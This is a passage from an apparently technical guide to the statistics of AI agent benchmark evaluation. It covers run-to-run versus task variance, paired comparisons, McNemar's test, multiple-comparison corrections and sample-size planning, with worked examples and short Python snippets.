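Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other, so those scores are a poor guide to its performance at the temperature people would use.

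Miller gives a further reason to leave the temperature unchanged. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from the runs. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance from the runs disappears, but the variance from the questions triples to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and averaging several runs no longer helps.

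#### Small differences early on

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the ninth and the 32nd.

In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens of reasoning. Then the first run proposed to search for the class, and the second proposed to check the source code. The first run assumed a file path and searched only that file. It found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

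Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a difference in wording can lead to a different strategy. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore expect results on longer tasks to vary more between runs. This is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark and didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied repeated attempts on the original OSWorld and found that ambiguous instructions, as well as the model itself, contribute to variation between runs. An agent may guess the intended meaning in one run and miss it in the next. Clearer instructions or a chance to ask the user could remove some of that variation.

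#### Five attempts instead of one

With five attempts per task, the results of two of the pairings spread out like this:

| Agent | All five succeed (pass^5) | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half the tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved fewer than a sixth reliably. Consistency seems to depend on the combination of model and scaffold, not just on the model. Bjarnason and colleagues take Devstral-2's narrower spread as a sign that stronger models are more consistent, but Devstral-2 also had the largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5, in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

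### How much ten runs help

Take Devstral-2 in nano-agent, with a score of 63.5% on 500 tasks. The total standard error of one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.635 \times 0.365}{500}} = 2.15 \text{ points}.$$

The ten run scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of tasks contributes $\sqrt{2.15^2 - 1.1^2}$, or about 1.85 points.

Averaging ten runs divides the run-to-run part by $\sqrt{10}$, which leaves 0.35 points. For a claim about these 500 tasks, that is the whole standard error, a third of what it was. For a claim about tasks of this kind, the standard error is $\sqrt{1.85^2 + 0.35^2}$, or 1.88 points. Nine extra runs, 4,500 more attempts, have reduced it by about an eighth. (The 1.85 points also treat the tasks as independent, so any correlation within Django or another repository would make the remaining error larger.)

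The standard deviation of 1.1 points is estimated from only ten numbers, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.0. Such an estimate can mislead, as it does for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where the run scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, out of a total standard error of 1.86. If 1.8 were the true value, the 500 tasks would be almost equally hard, which is very unlikely.

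Wang recommends using the results for each task instead of only the overall score of each run. In a simulated example with 100 tasks and five runs, this made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller. Devstral-2's pass@5 and pass^5 figures allow a rough check of this sort. If the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the figures imply a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2 points, which is consistent with the worked example.

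#### Diminishing returns

Miller derives the formula for several attempts per task and applies it to tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Even infinitely many would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from variation between tasks. Four attempts reduce the standard error by 29%, and infinitely many would reduce it by 42%.

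Miller's rule is to stop adding attempts once the run-to-run variance, divided by the number of attempts, is much smaller than the variance between tasks. Devstral-2 is already close to that point with a single attempt, since only about a quarter of its variance comes from the runs.

#### Do not count attempts as tasks

Repeated attempts at a task form a cluster, so ten runs of 500 tasks are not equivalent to one run of 5,000 tasks. For Devstral-2, putting $n = 5{,}000$ into the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.68 points. That is about a third of the correct value for a claim about tasks of this kind (1.88) and about twice the correct value for a claim about these 500 tasks (0.35). It is too large for the second claim because it includes some of the variation between tasks, which doesn't matter if the tasks are fixed. Pooling the attempts this way is correct only if every task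 is equally hard.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend the pooled formula early in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* and later give the correct one, which separates variation between runs from variation between tasks. Their published intervals are much wider than the pooled formula would give. GPT-5 with web search attempted 86 questions 64 times each and answered correctly in 54.2% of attempts, with an interval from 44.9% to 63.5%, or 9.3 points on either side. Treating all 5,504 attempts as independent would have shrunk that margin to about 1.3 points.

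To get the standard error for tasks of this kind, average the attempts at each task first, then take the standard deviation of those averages and divide by $\sqrt{n}$. For these tasks only, use the variance within each task. This code does both for the results of five runs on 32 tasks, where one task never passed, three passed once, and so on up to 15 that always passed:

```python
import numpy as np
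passes = [0]*1 + [1]*3 + [2]*5 + [3]*4 + [4]*4 + [5]*15
x = np.array([[1]*c + [0]*(5 - c) for c in passes])  # rows: tasks, columns: runs
n, m = x.shape
np.sqrt(x.var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean() / (n * m))  # these tasks: 0.028
x.mean(axis=1).std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)          # tasks of this kind: 0.056
```

### The split differs between benchmarks

The results in the code come from *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding assistants with 16 scenarios, each run with both a neutral and a rude simulated user. The researchers ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the automatic checks in every run, one failed in every run, and the other 16 passed in only some runs.

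For comparison, *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures the speed of computer-use agents on 50 short tasks. In five runs, the agent got full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two tasks, and never on six. The table splits the standard error, in percentage points, into between-run and between-task parts for both benchmarks and for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | pass@1 | Run-to-run part, one run | Task part | Total, one run | Total, five runs |
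|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Devstral-2) | 500 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| AgentLens (GLM-5.1) | 32 | 72.5% | 6.3 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| cua-speedrun | 50 | 87.2% | 1.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Four more runs cut the total error by 30% on AgentLens but barely change it on cua-speedrun. The cua-speedrun score varies little between runs, but its 95% margin for tasks of this kind is still about nine points, so an evaluator who saw only the variation between runs might think the score was more precise than it is.

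The AgentLens result probably isn't typical, because Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose a mid-range model that was inconsistent enough to expose variation. The task component in the table is probably also too small, because the 32 combinations are 16 scenarios, each used twice.

Half the combinations were unstable, yet they describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points and the benchmark as stable overall. The stability they describe is that of their quality index, which had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points over the five runs. The pass rate is one of six components in that index, so a six-point change in the pass rate moves the index by only one point.

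#### Intraclass correlation

The share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, as in the previous section, but here each task is a cluster and its attempts are the members. It is about 0.74 for Devstral-2, 0.37 for AgentLens and 0.93 for cua-speedrun. Averaging $m$ runs multiplies the variance of one run's score by $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$, so more runs cannot reduce the variance below $\rho$ times its single-run value.

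Mustahsan and colleagues measured it on GAIA, a set of assistant questions that need reasoning and tools, with 64 attempts per question. Both models in this comparison could search the web.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o correlation | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
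| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

The correlation is a ratio, so it can rise because the questions have become more unequal for the model, even if the model is no steadier. They suggest that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too, and they read the increase from 0.30 to 0.63 on Level 3 as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply that a single run over the Level 3 questions has a standard deviation of about 6 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5's score is less repeatable despite its higher correlation. GPT-4o's score varies less partly because it nearly always fails. The correlation is useful for deciding whether more runs would help, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

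The estimate also needs care when there are few attempts per task, because luck in the task averages makes the tasks look more unequal than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on Level 3 was 0.43 with two attempts per question, and it fell steadily to 0.30 as they added attempts. Most of that fall comes from not correcting the spread of the task averages for this luck. With $m$ attempts per task, subtracting the run-to-run variance divided by $m$ from the variance of the task averages removes the bias.

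### Claims about a training method

So far the agent has been a finished product. A developer choosing between two downloadable models gets those exact weights, so it doesn't matter how a second training run would have turned out. But a paper that proposes a new training method makes a claim about models that nobody has trained yet, and this adds a third source of variation. If the researchers train $r$ models independently and test each with $m$ attempts at the same $n$ tasks, the standard error is roughly

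$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{r} + \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{r\,m}\right)},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of the true score between trained models. With a single trained model, $r$ is 1, and neither more tasks nor more attempts reduce the first term. An unlucky training run can lower the results on many tasks together, whereas bad luck in one attempt affects only that attempt.

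Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured this variation while repairing specific faults in Holo3, a computer-use model with 35 billion parameters. On a copy of the job site Indeed, for example, the model wrongly treated the filter for remote jobs as already switched on. They trained it to click the filter and then counted how often it did so at the right moment. Five training runs gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. In an earlier draft, they had reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that training could not fix the fault. They now retract that claim.

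Some repairs varied much less between training runs. For example, teaching the model to stop once it had placed an order on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr worked 97% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs.

To find the source of the variation, they collected three separate batches of training data for each of three faults and trained eight models on each batch. Retesting the same trained model gave the same result, so the evaluation added almost no variance. The training seed, which researchers most often vary, accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance. For the Indeed fault, the choice of data batch accounted for 48%, and most of the rest was variation between training runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. The 48% is a rough estimate because it comes from only three batches, but it suggests that repeating a training run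 on the same data with new seeds can miss much of the variation.

Sahu and Pandey estimate that if run-to-run variation were as large as in their least stable repairs, a true gain of 7.7 points, the size of one published improvement on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, would appear as a loss in 33% to 44% of comparisons with one training run each. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a typical benchmark, because it is based on the variation in how well a model learns one particular click, which has a standard deviation of about 30 points. A benchmark score averages many different tasks and should vary less. Finding out how much less would require training the same agent several times and running each version on the full benchmark.

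## Compare two agents on the same tasks

On OSWorld 2.0, the Wilson interval runs from 12.3% to 26.9% for Opus 4.8 and from 8.6% to 21.7% for Opus 4.7. The overlap doesn't show that the benchmark can't separate the models. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores is more than twice the margin of error of one score. But independent errors partly cancel, so the margin of error of the gap is only about 1.4 times (√2) that of one score.

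Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the results is statistically significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, where a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, and results with p-values below 0.05 are usually called significant. In several informal polls described in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, a large majority of scientists got a case like this wrong.

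Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap misses some real differences, but if the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The check misses even more real differences when both agents have attempted the same tasks.

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| A fails | 28 | 52 | 80 |
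| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

Agent A succeeds on 60% of the tasks and agent B on 54%. The usual intervals are 53.2% to 66.8% for A and 47.1% to 60.9% for B. With scores in this range, the intervals would overlap unless A led by almost 14 points.

### The standard error of the gap

If the agents had attempted different tasks, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} = \sqrt{3.46^2 + 3.52^2} = 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

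The 95% interval for A's lead would be 6 ± 9.7 points.

With the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract B's result from A's on each task. The difference is 1 on the $n_A = 40$ tasks that only A solves, −1 on the $n_B = 28$ that only B solves, and 0 on the other 132. The average difference is still 6 points, but its standard error now comes from the spread of these 200 differences:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{n_A+n_B}{n} - \left(\frac{n_A-n_B}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.34 - 0.0036}{200}} = 4.1 \text{ points}.$$

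The interval for A's lead is 6 ± 8.0 points, or about −2 to +14. It still includes zero, so the data don't establish which agent is better, but it is a sixth narrower than the unpaired interval.

Wang uses exams to explain the gain. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, B may just have had easier questions. If both sat the same exam, B's questions can't have been easier. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both agents' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect.

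How much it removes depends on how far the agents agree about which tasks are hard. If their results were unrelated, both would solve about 65 of the 200 tasks (0.60 × 0.54 × 200). They actually have 80 in common, which is a correlation $r$ of 0.31. Miller gives the general relation:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Here pairing cuts the variance by 31%. An unpaired comparison would need about 290 tasks per agent to be as precise. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra runs, only each agent's result on each task. A negative correlation between the agents' results would make the paired error larger than the unpaired one, but tasks that are hard for one agent are rarely easy for another.

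If tasks come in related groups, such as code repositories, the clustered formula from earlier also applies to the differences. In simulations with up to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true difference too rarely when there were few questions. They recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results. As a simpler alternative that ignores the pairing, they suggest drawing success rates for each agent from its own Beta distribution and subtracting one agent's from the other's.

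### McNemar's test

The 132 tasks on which A and B had the same outcome give no information about which agent is better. McNemar's test, a form of the sign test, uses only the other 68. If the agents were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising a split of 40 to 28 would then be:

$$z = \frac{n_A - n_B}{\sqrt{n_A + n_B}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{68}} = 1.46, \qquad p = 0.15.$$

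With 68 disagreements, A would have to win at least 43 of them, for a lead of 9 points, to get below 0.05.

Wang shows that this test, the bootstrap and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer. They differ slightly because the test assumes a true gap of zero, which makes the standard error 4.12 points instead of 4.10.

The formula above uses a normal approximation. The exact version of the test adds up coin-toss probabilities and gives p = 0.18. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference, where a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The exact test gave false alarms 2.0% of the time on average, so it is too cautious and misses real differences. The normal approximation averaged 4.3%, and its rate exceeded 5% in 29%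 of the scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%.

They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the exact p-value. It never went over 5% and detected real differences almost as often as the normal approximation. For A and B it gives 0.148:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest
a, b = 40, 28                            # solved only by A, only by B
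exact = binomtest(a, a + b).pvalue       # 0.182
mid_p = exact - binom.pmf(a, a + b, 0.5) # 0.148 (if a == b, subtract half)
```

Checking whether two agents' separate intervals overlap can miss a difference that a paired test detects. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven combinations of model, effort setting and scaffold one attempt at each of 110 programming tasks in the game engine Unreal. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5, at high effort, solved 34.5%. Their intervals, 37% to 56% and about 26% to 43%, overlap, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.07. But Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, while GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Fable 5 did not, and the exact McNemar test on those 29 tasks gives p = 0.024.

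### Several attempts per task

When each agent makes several attempts, the evaluator should average each agent's attempts at each task and subtract B's average from A's. The standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$ is the standard error of the mean difference. The simple form of McNemar's test no longer applies, because the difference on a task can now be a fraction such as 0.2 or 0.6. The evaluator should not treat five attempts at each of 200 tasks as 1,000 pairs, for the same reasons that apply to a single score. A's individual runs don't need to be matched with B's, because the averages use all of them.

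As with a single score, the variance has a part from the tasks and a part from the runs. With $m$ attempts by each agent, and success probabilities $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ on task $i$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}) + \frac{E[p_{A,i}(1-p_{A,i})] + E[p_{B,i}(1-p_{B,i})]}{m}\right)}.$$

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the effect of task difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance from luck in individual attempts adds up, because each agent's luck is separate. Variation between runs therefore makes up a larger share of the variance for a gap than for a single score, and averaging over runs reduces that variance by a larger fraction.

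Suppose that in the example each agent has a run-to-run variance of 0.12, half of A's total of 0.24:

| | A's score alone | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from tasks | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| Variance from runs, one attempt | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Standard error, one attempt | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error, five attempts | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Standard error, unlimited attempts | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |

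Five attempts cut the error of A's score by 23% and the error of its lead by 34%. If the lead stayed at 6 points, its interval would be about 0.7 to 11.3, which excludes zero. The lead might shrink, though, because the first 6 points may have been partly luck.

With few attempts per task, some luck from the attempts remains in the estimate of the task part, which needs the same correction as for a single score. The correction matters more when comparing two agents because the true task part is small. In Wang's test with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

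### How large the error usually is

Wang wanted to know whether these quantities follow a pattern, so that most evaluators wouldn't need to calculate them from scratch. Wang's method, all-pairs comparison, uses many models' question-by-question results on a benchmark to compute the paired standard error for every pair of models. Wang applied it to more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. The plots omit pairs whose gap was too large to be in doubt.

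On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength was close to that of one model's score:

$$\text{SE}(A-B) \approx \text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Two independent scores would give √2 times as much, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models. Wang derives the same figure by assuming that both models have the same success probability on each question and that these probabilities follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1.

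For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on GameEngineBench, the rule predicts a standard error of 4.8 points, which matches the value calculated from the 21 and 8 tasks where their results differed. GPT-5.5's results at two effort settings differed on only 17 tasks, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points, while the rule predicts 4.5. For the invented agents A and B, the rule predicts 3.5 points, but their results give 4.1 because they are less alike than most pairs.

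*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models once each on 413 legal research questions and reported a standard error for each score. Opus 4.8 came first with 42.9% and a standard error of 2.4 points, so by the rule a rival would have to score about 4.7 points lower to be distinguishable from it. GPT-5.5, at 40.0%, is too close. Of the twelve gaps between neighbours in the ranking, only two are large enough: Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GLM-5.2 (38.5% to 31.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro over Kimi K2.6 (20.8% to 15.5%).

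#### Runs usually matter more than tasks

Wang also found that in paired comparisons, the variance from runs is usually larger than the variance from tasks. On MATH500, the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. Averaging several answers can therefore sharpen a comparison a good deal. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex, for models that solve about half of them:

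| Method | Standard error of the gap | Observed gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either improvement alone reduces the detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4. (The last column is the gap an evaluator must observe. If the true gap were exactly that large, the test would detect it only about half the time.)

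Another of Wang's examples uses SWE-bench Verified. Two training runs, A and B, start from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and B scores higher than A throughout training. An unpaired bootstrap finds no significant difference. Pairing the tasks gives a z-score of 1.7, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raises it to 3.5. This increase is about what the formula predicts, since the task part of the error was only a sixth of the run part.

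Each model was trained only once, so the z-score of 3.5 applies to these two models, not to the methods used to train them. The models were also unusually similar, so comparing other agents on the same tasks may help less. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, a single run's score on the 500 tasks had a total standard error of 2.15 points, and variation between runs alone had a standard error of 1.1. If Wang's rule holds for the gap between Devstral-2 and a similar agent, the gap's total error is also about 2.15 points, and the error from variation between runs is 1.1 × √2, or 1.6. Ten runs of each agent would reduce the gap's total error by about a quarter, to about 1.6 points, compared with a reduction of an eighth for Devstral-2's score alone.

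#### Limits of the rule and of averaging

All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong, and the analysis doesn't account for clusters of related tasks. The SWE-bench leaderboard has only one attempt per task, so it confirms the rule for the total error but can't show how much comes from runs. The split between runs and tasks also depends on the settings. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, most of the error came from runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from tasks at 0.2, though the total hardly changed. The rule fails when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, where their errors look almost independent. It also failed for two SWE-bench submissions from the same system, SWE-Fixer, which differed by a fixed filter rather than a fresh attempt.

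Wang points out that if B has a 61% chance of success on every task and A has 60%, enough attempts will make the difference statistically significant, so an evaluator also has to decide how large a gap matters. Wang also warns that a higher average isn't better for every use. Suppose A succeeds 10% of the time on every task, while B always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest. B's pass@1 is 50% against A's 10%. But if a program can reliably check the results, A can retry until it has solved every task, while B will stay at 50%.

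Paired errors are also hard to put on a leaderboard, because each one applies to a pair of agents and a single error bar beside each score can't show them all. Wang suggests that benchmark makers publish all the paired comparisons, or at least the result of each task so that others can calculate the comparisons.

### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard with 26 agents has 325 pairs of agents. If all the agents were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 16 significant differences by chance.

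La and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons on GameEngineBench by applying Holm's method to all 55 pairs. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 55, the next by 54, and so on, which keeps the chance of even one false claim below 5%. The comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 had the 36th smallest p-value, so its p-value of 0.024 was multiplied by 20, giving 0.48. The correction reduced the number of pairs significant at the 5% level from 38 to 27.

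The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, usually to 5%. It ranks the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than its rank times $0.05/M$, and counts that p-value and all smaller ones as significant. On La and colleagues' p-values, it would keep 37 pairs, including Fable 5 over GPT-5.5.

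The right correction depends on the claim. Huang (2026) argues in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that an ordinary interval is enough for a single pair named in advance, but a claim about the winner of a whole group needs a correction for the group. A developer who set out to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 could therefore use the p-value of 0.024 without correction, but one who chose the pair after seeing the ranking would need to correct it.

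Huang applied this to the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified. Uncorrected intervals failed to separate 39 of the 45 pairs, and intervals corrected for making all 45 comparisons separated none. The leaderboard can probably distinguish more pairs than this suggests, because Huang gave each of the twelve repositories equal weight. Flask's single task therefore counts as much as Django's 231 tasks combined. Under this weighting, one leading submission has an interval of 69% to 83%, about twice as wide as the interval for its ordinary score.

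#### Terminal-Bench 2.0

A 2026 LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reanalyses the public results of 26 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with at least five attempts per task. It compares all 325 pairs of agents using a task-clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks with all their attempts, and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The analysis distinguishes 77% of all pairs, but only one of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

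The two results are consistent because agents next to each other in the ranking have similar scores by definition, and most pairs are further apart. The leaderboard can separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is little evidence of whether the sixth-placed agent is better than the seventh. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the intervals half as wide.

The post attributes this to the small number of tasks, because each agent's results were fairly consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. That conclusion is probably right, but the reasoning is incomplete, because those correlations describe single scores and much of the variation between tasks cancels when two agents are compared on the same tasks. With a correlation of 0.65 and Wang's rule, differences between runs would account for about 70% of the variance of the gap between two agents after one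 attempt per task, and about a third after five. Adding tasks would help more than adding attempts, which would help a little.

The post also calls the pairs it couldn't distinguish "statistically equivalent", but its test doesn't show equivalence. Greenland and colleagues point out that a large p-value often means only that the data can't discriminate between many possibilities. In the worked example, the comparison of agents A and B has a p-value of 0.15, but the results are compatible with a 14-point lead for A. Showing that two agents are equivalent requires a different test, with a stated margin below which a gap is too small to matter.

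La and colleagues also call their unresolved pairs ties, which is misleading. In their results, Fable 5 "ties" with GPT-5.5 at high effort, which "ties" with GPT-5.5 at medium effort. But Fable 5 is significantly better than GPT-5.5 at medium effort. It solved 23 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed at that setting, and failed only one that GPT-5.5 solved. The three can't all be equal, so at least one of the ties must be a real difference that 110 tasks were too few to detect.

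## Decide how many tasks and how many runs are needed

An evaluator can estimate before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough to separate two agents. The calculation involves three quantities:

- The false-positive rate is the probability of declaring a difference between two equally good agents, usually 5%.
- Power is the probability of detecting a true gap of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%.
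- The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a design would detect with that power.

The two Opus models solved 20 and 15 of the 108 tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a gap of 4.6 points. By Wang's rule, the standard error of this gap is about 3.5 points, so an observed gap must reach about 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 4.6 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Low power also exaggerates the differences that an evaluator does find. In this case, any gap large enough to be significant would be at least one and a half times the true one.

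The problem predates agent benchmarks. In 2020, Card and colleagues argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that comparisons in language processing routinely had too little statistical power. More questions help, but they don't separate every pair of models ranked next to each other. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were smaller than the benchmark could detect with 80% power, even with its 12,032 questions.

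### The sample-size formula

Let $s$ be the standard error of the observed gap between two agents. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the evaluator declares a difference when the observed gap is more than $1.96s$ from zero. If the true gap is $\delta$, the observed gap scatters around $\delta$ and lands above $\delta - 0.84s$ in 80% of studies. For 80% power, that point must sit at the threshold:

$$\delta - 0.84s = 1.96s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = 2.80s.$$

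With $n$ tasks and $K$ attempts by each agent at each task, the paired formula from the previous section gives $s^2 = (\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K)/n$. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference in success probability, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the agents' run-to-run variances. Substituting $s$ and solving for $n$ gives Miller's formula:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

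Miller's worked example assumes that each agent's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents. Each agent's probabilities then have a variance of 1/12, and their covariance is 1/24. The variance of the difference is

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} - 2\times\frac{1}{24} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

The 2024 version of the paper mistakenly uses 1/9 here, which gives 969 tasks for detecting a 3-point gap with no run-to-run variance. The correct number is 727. The same error affects a second example, with 198 tasks, where the paper has the minimum detectable difference falling from 13.2 points to 7.5 when attempts per task increase from one to ten. It actually falls from 12.9 points to 6.8.

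Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The corrected number is lower, but it applies only if the evaluator has averaged out all run-to-run variation. Under the same assumptions, each agent has a run-to-run variance of 1/6, so with one attempt per task the runs contribute four times as much variance as the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for 80% power.

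| True gap | One attempt per task | Five attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 327 | 118 | 65 |
| 5 points | 1,308 | 471 | 262 |
| 3 points | 3,634 | 1,308 | 727 |

Halving the gap you want to detect quadruples the number of tasks you need. Among the benchmarks listed earlier, only Agents' Last Exam, with over 1,000 tasks, comes close to the number needed to detect a 5-point gap with one attempt per task.

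The table probably overstates somewhat how many tasks are needed to compare real agents. Miller's correlation of 0.5 is between success probabilities. Luck in single attempts lowers the correlation between actual results to 1/6, whereas Wang's rule implies about 0.5. For agents that solve about half the tasks, Wang's rule gives 196, 785 and 2,180 tasks in the first column. Kotawala gives an example in between, where distinguishing 65% from 60% takes 1,028 tasks if the results have a correlation of 0.30. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives only 515 because it counts the variance of just one agent.

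A pilot is the best source for the variances. Both agents attempt some of the tasks several times, and the evaluator separates the two parts of the variance as described earlier. This function then gives the number of tasks:

```python
from scipy.stats import norm
def tasks_needed(gap, task_var, run_var_a, run_var_b, k, alpha=0.05, power=0.8):
    z = norm.ppf(1 - alpha/2) + norm.ppf(power)
    return z**2 * (task_var + (run_var_a + run_var_b)/k) / gap**2
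tasks_needed(0.05, 1/12, 1/6, 1/6, k=5)   # 471
```

Raising the power to 90% requires a third more tasks. Dividing the 5% false-positive rate among all 45 pairs of models in a top ten more than doubles the number of tasks needed. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so a benchmark with many tasks from the same repository needs more tasks than the formula gives.

### More tasks or more attempts

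For a given number of attempts, new tasks are worth more than repeats. If each agent makes $N = nK$ attempts in total, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{K\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{N},$$

which is smallest when $K = 1$. In Miller's example, detecting a 5-point gap takes 1,308 attempts per agent if every attempt is at a new task, but 2,355 if each agent makes five attempts at each of 471 tasks.

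That comparison leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. If a new task costs $w$ to write and one attempt by both agents costs $c$, the cheapest design for a given precision has

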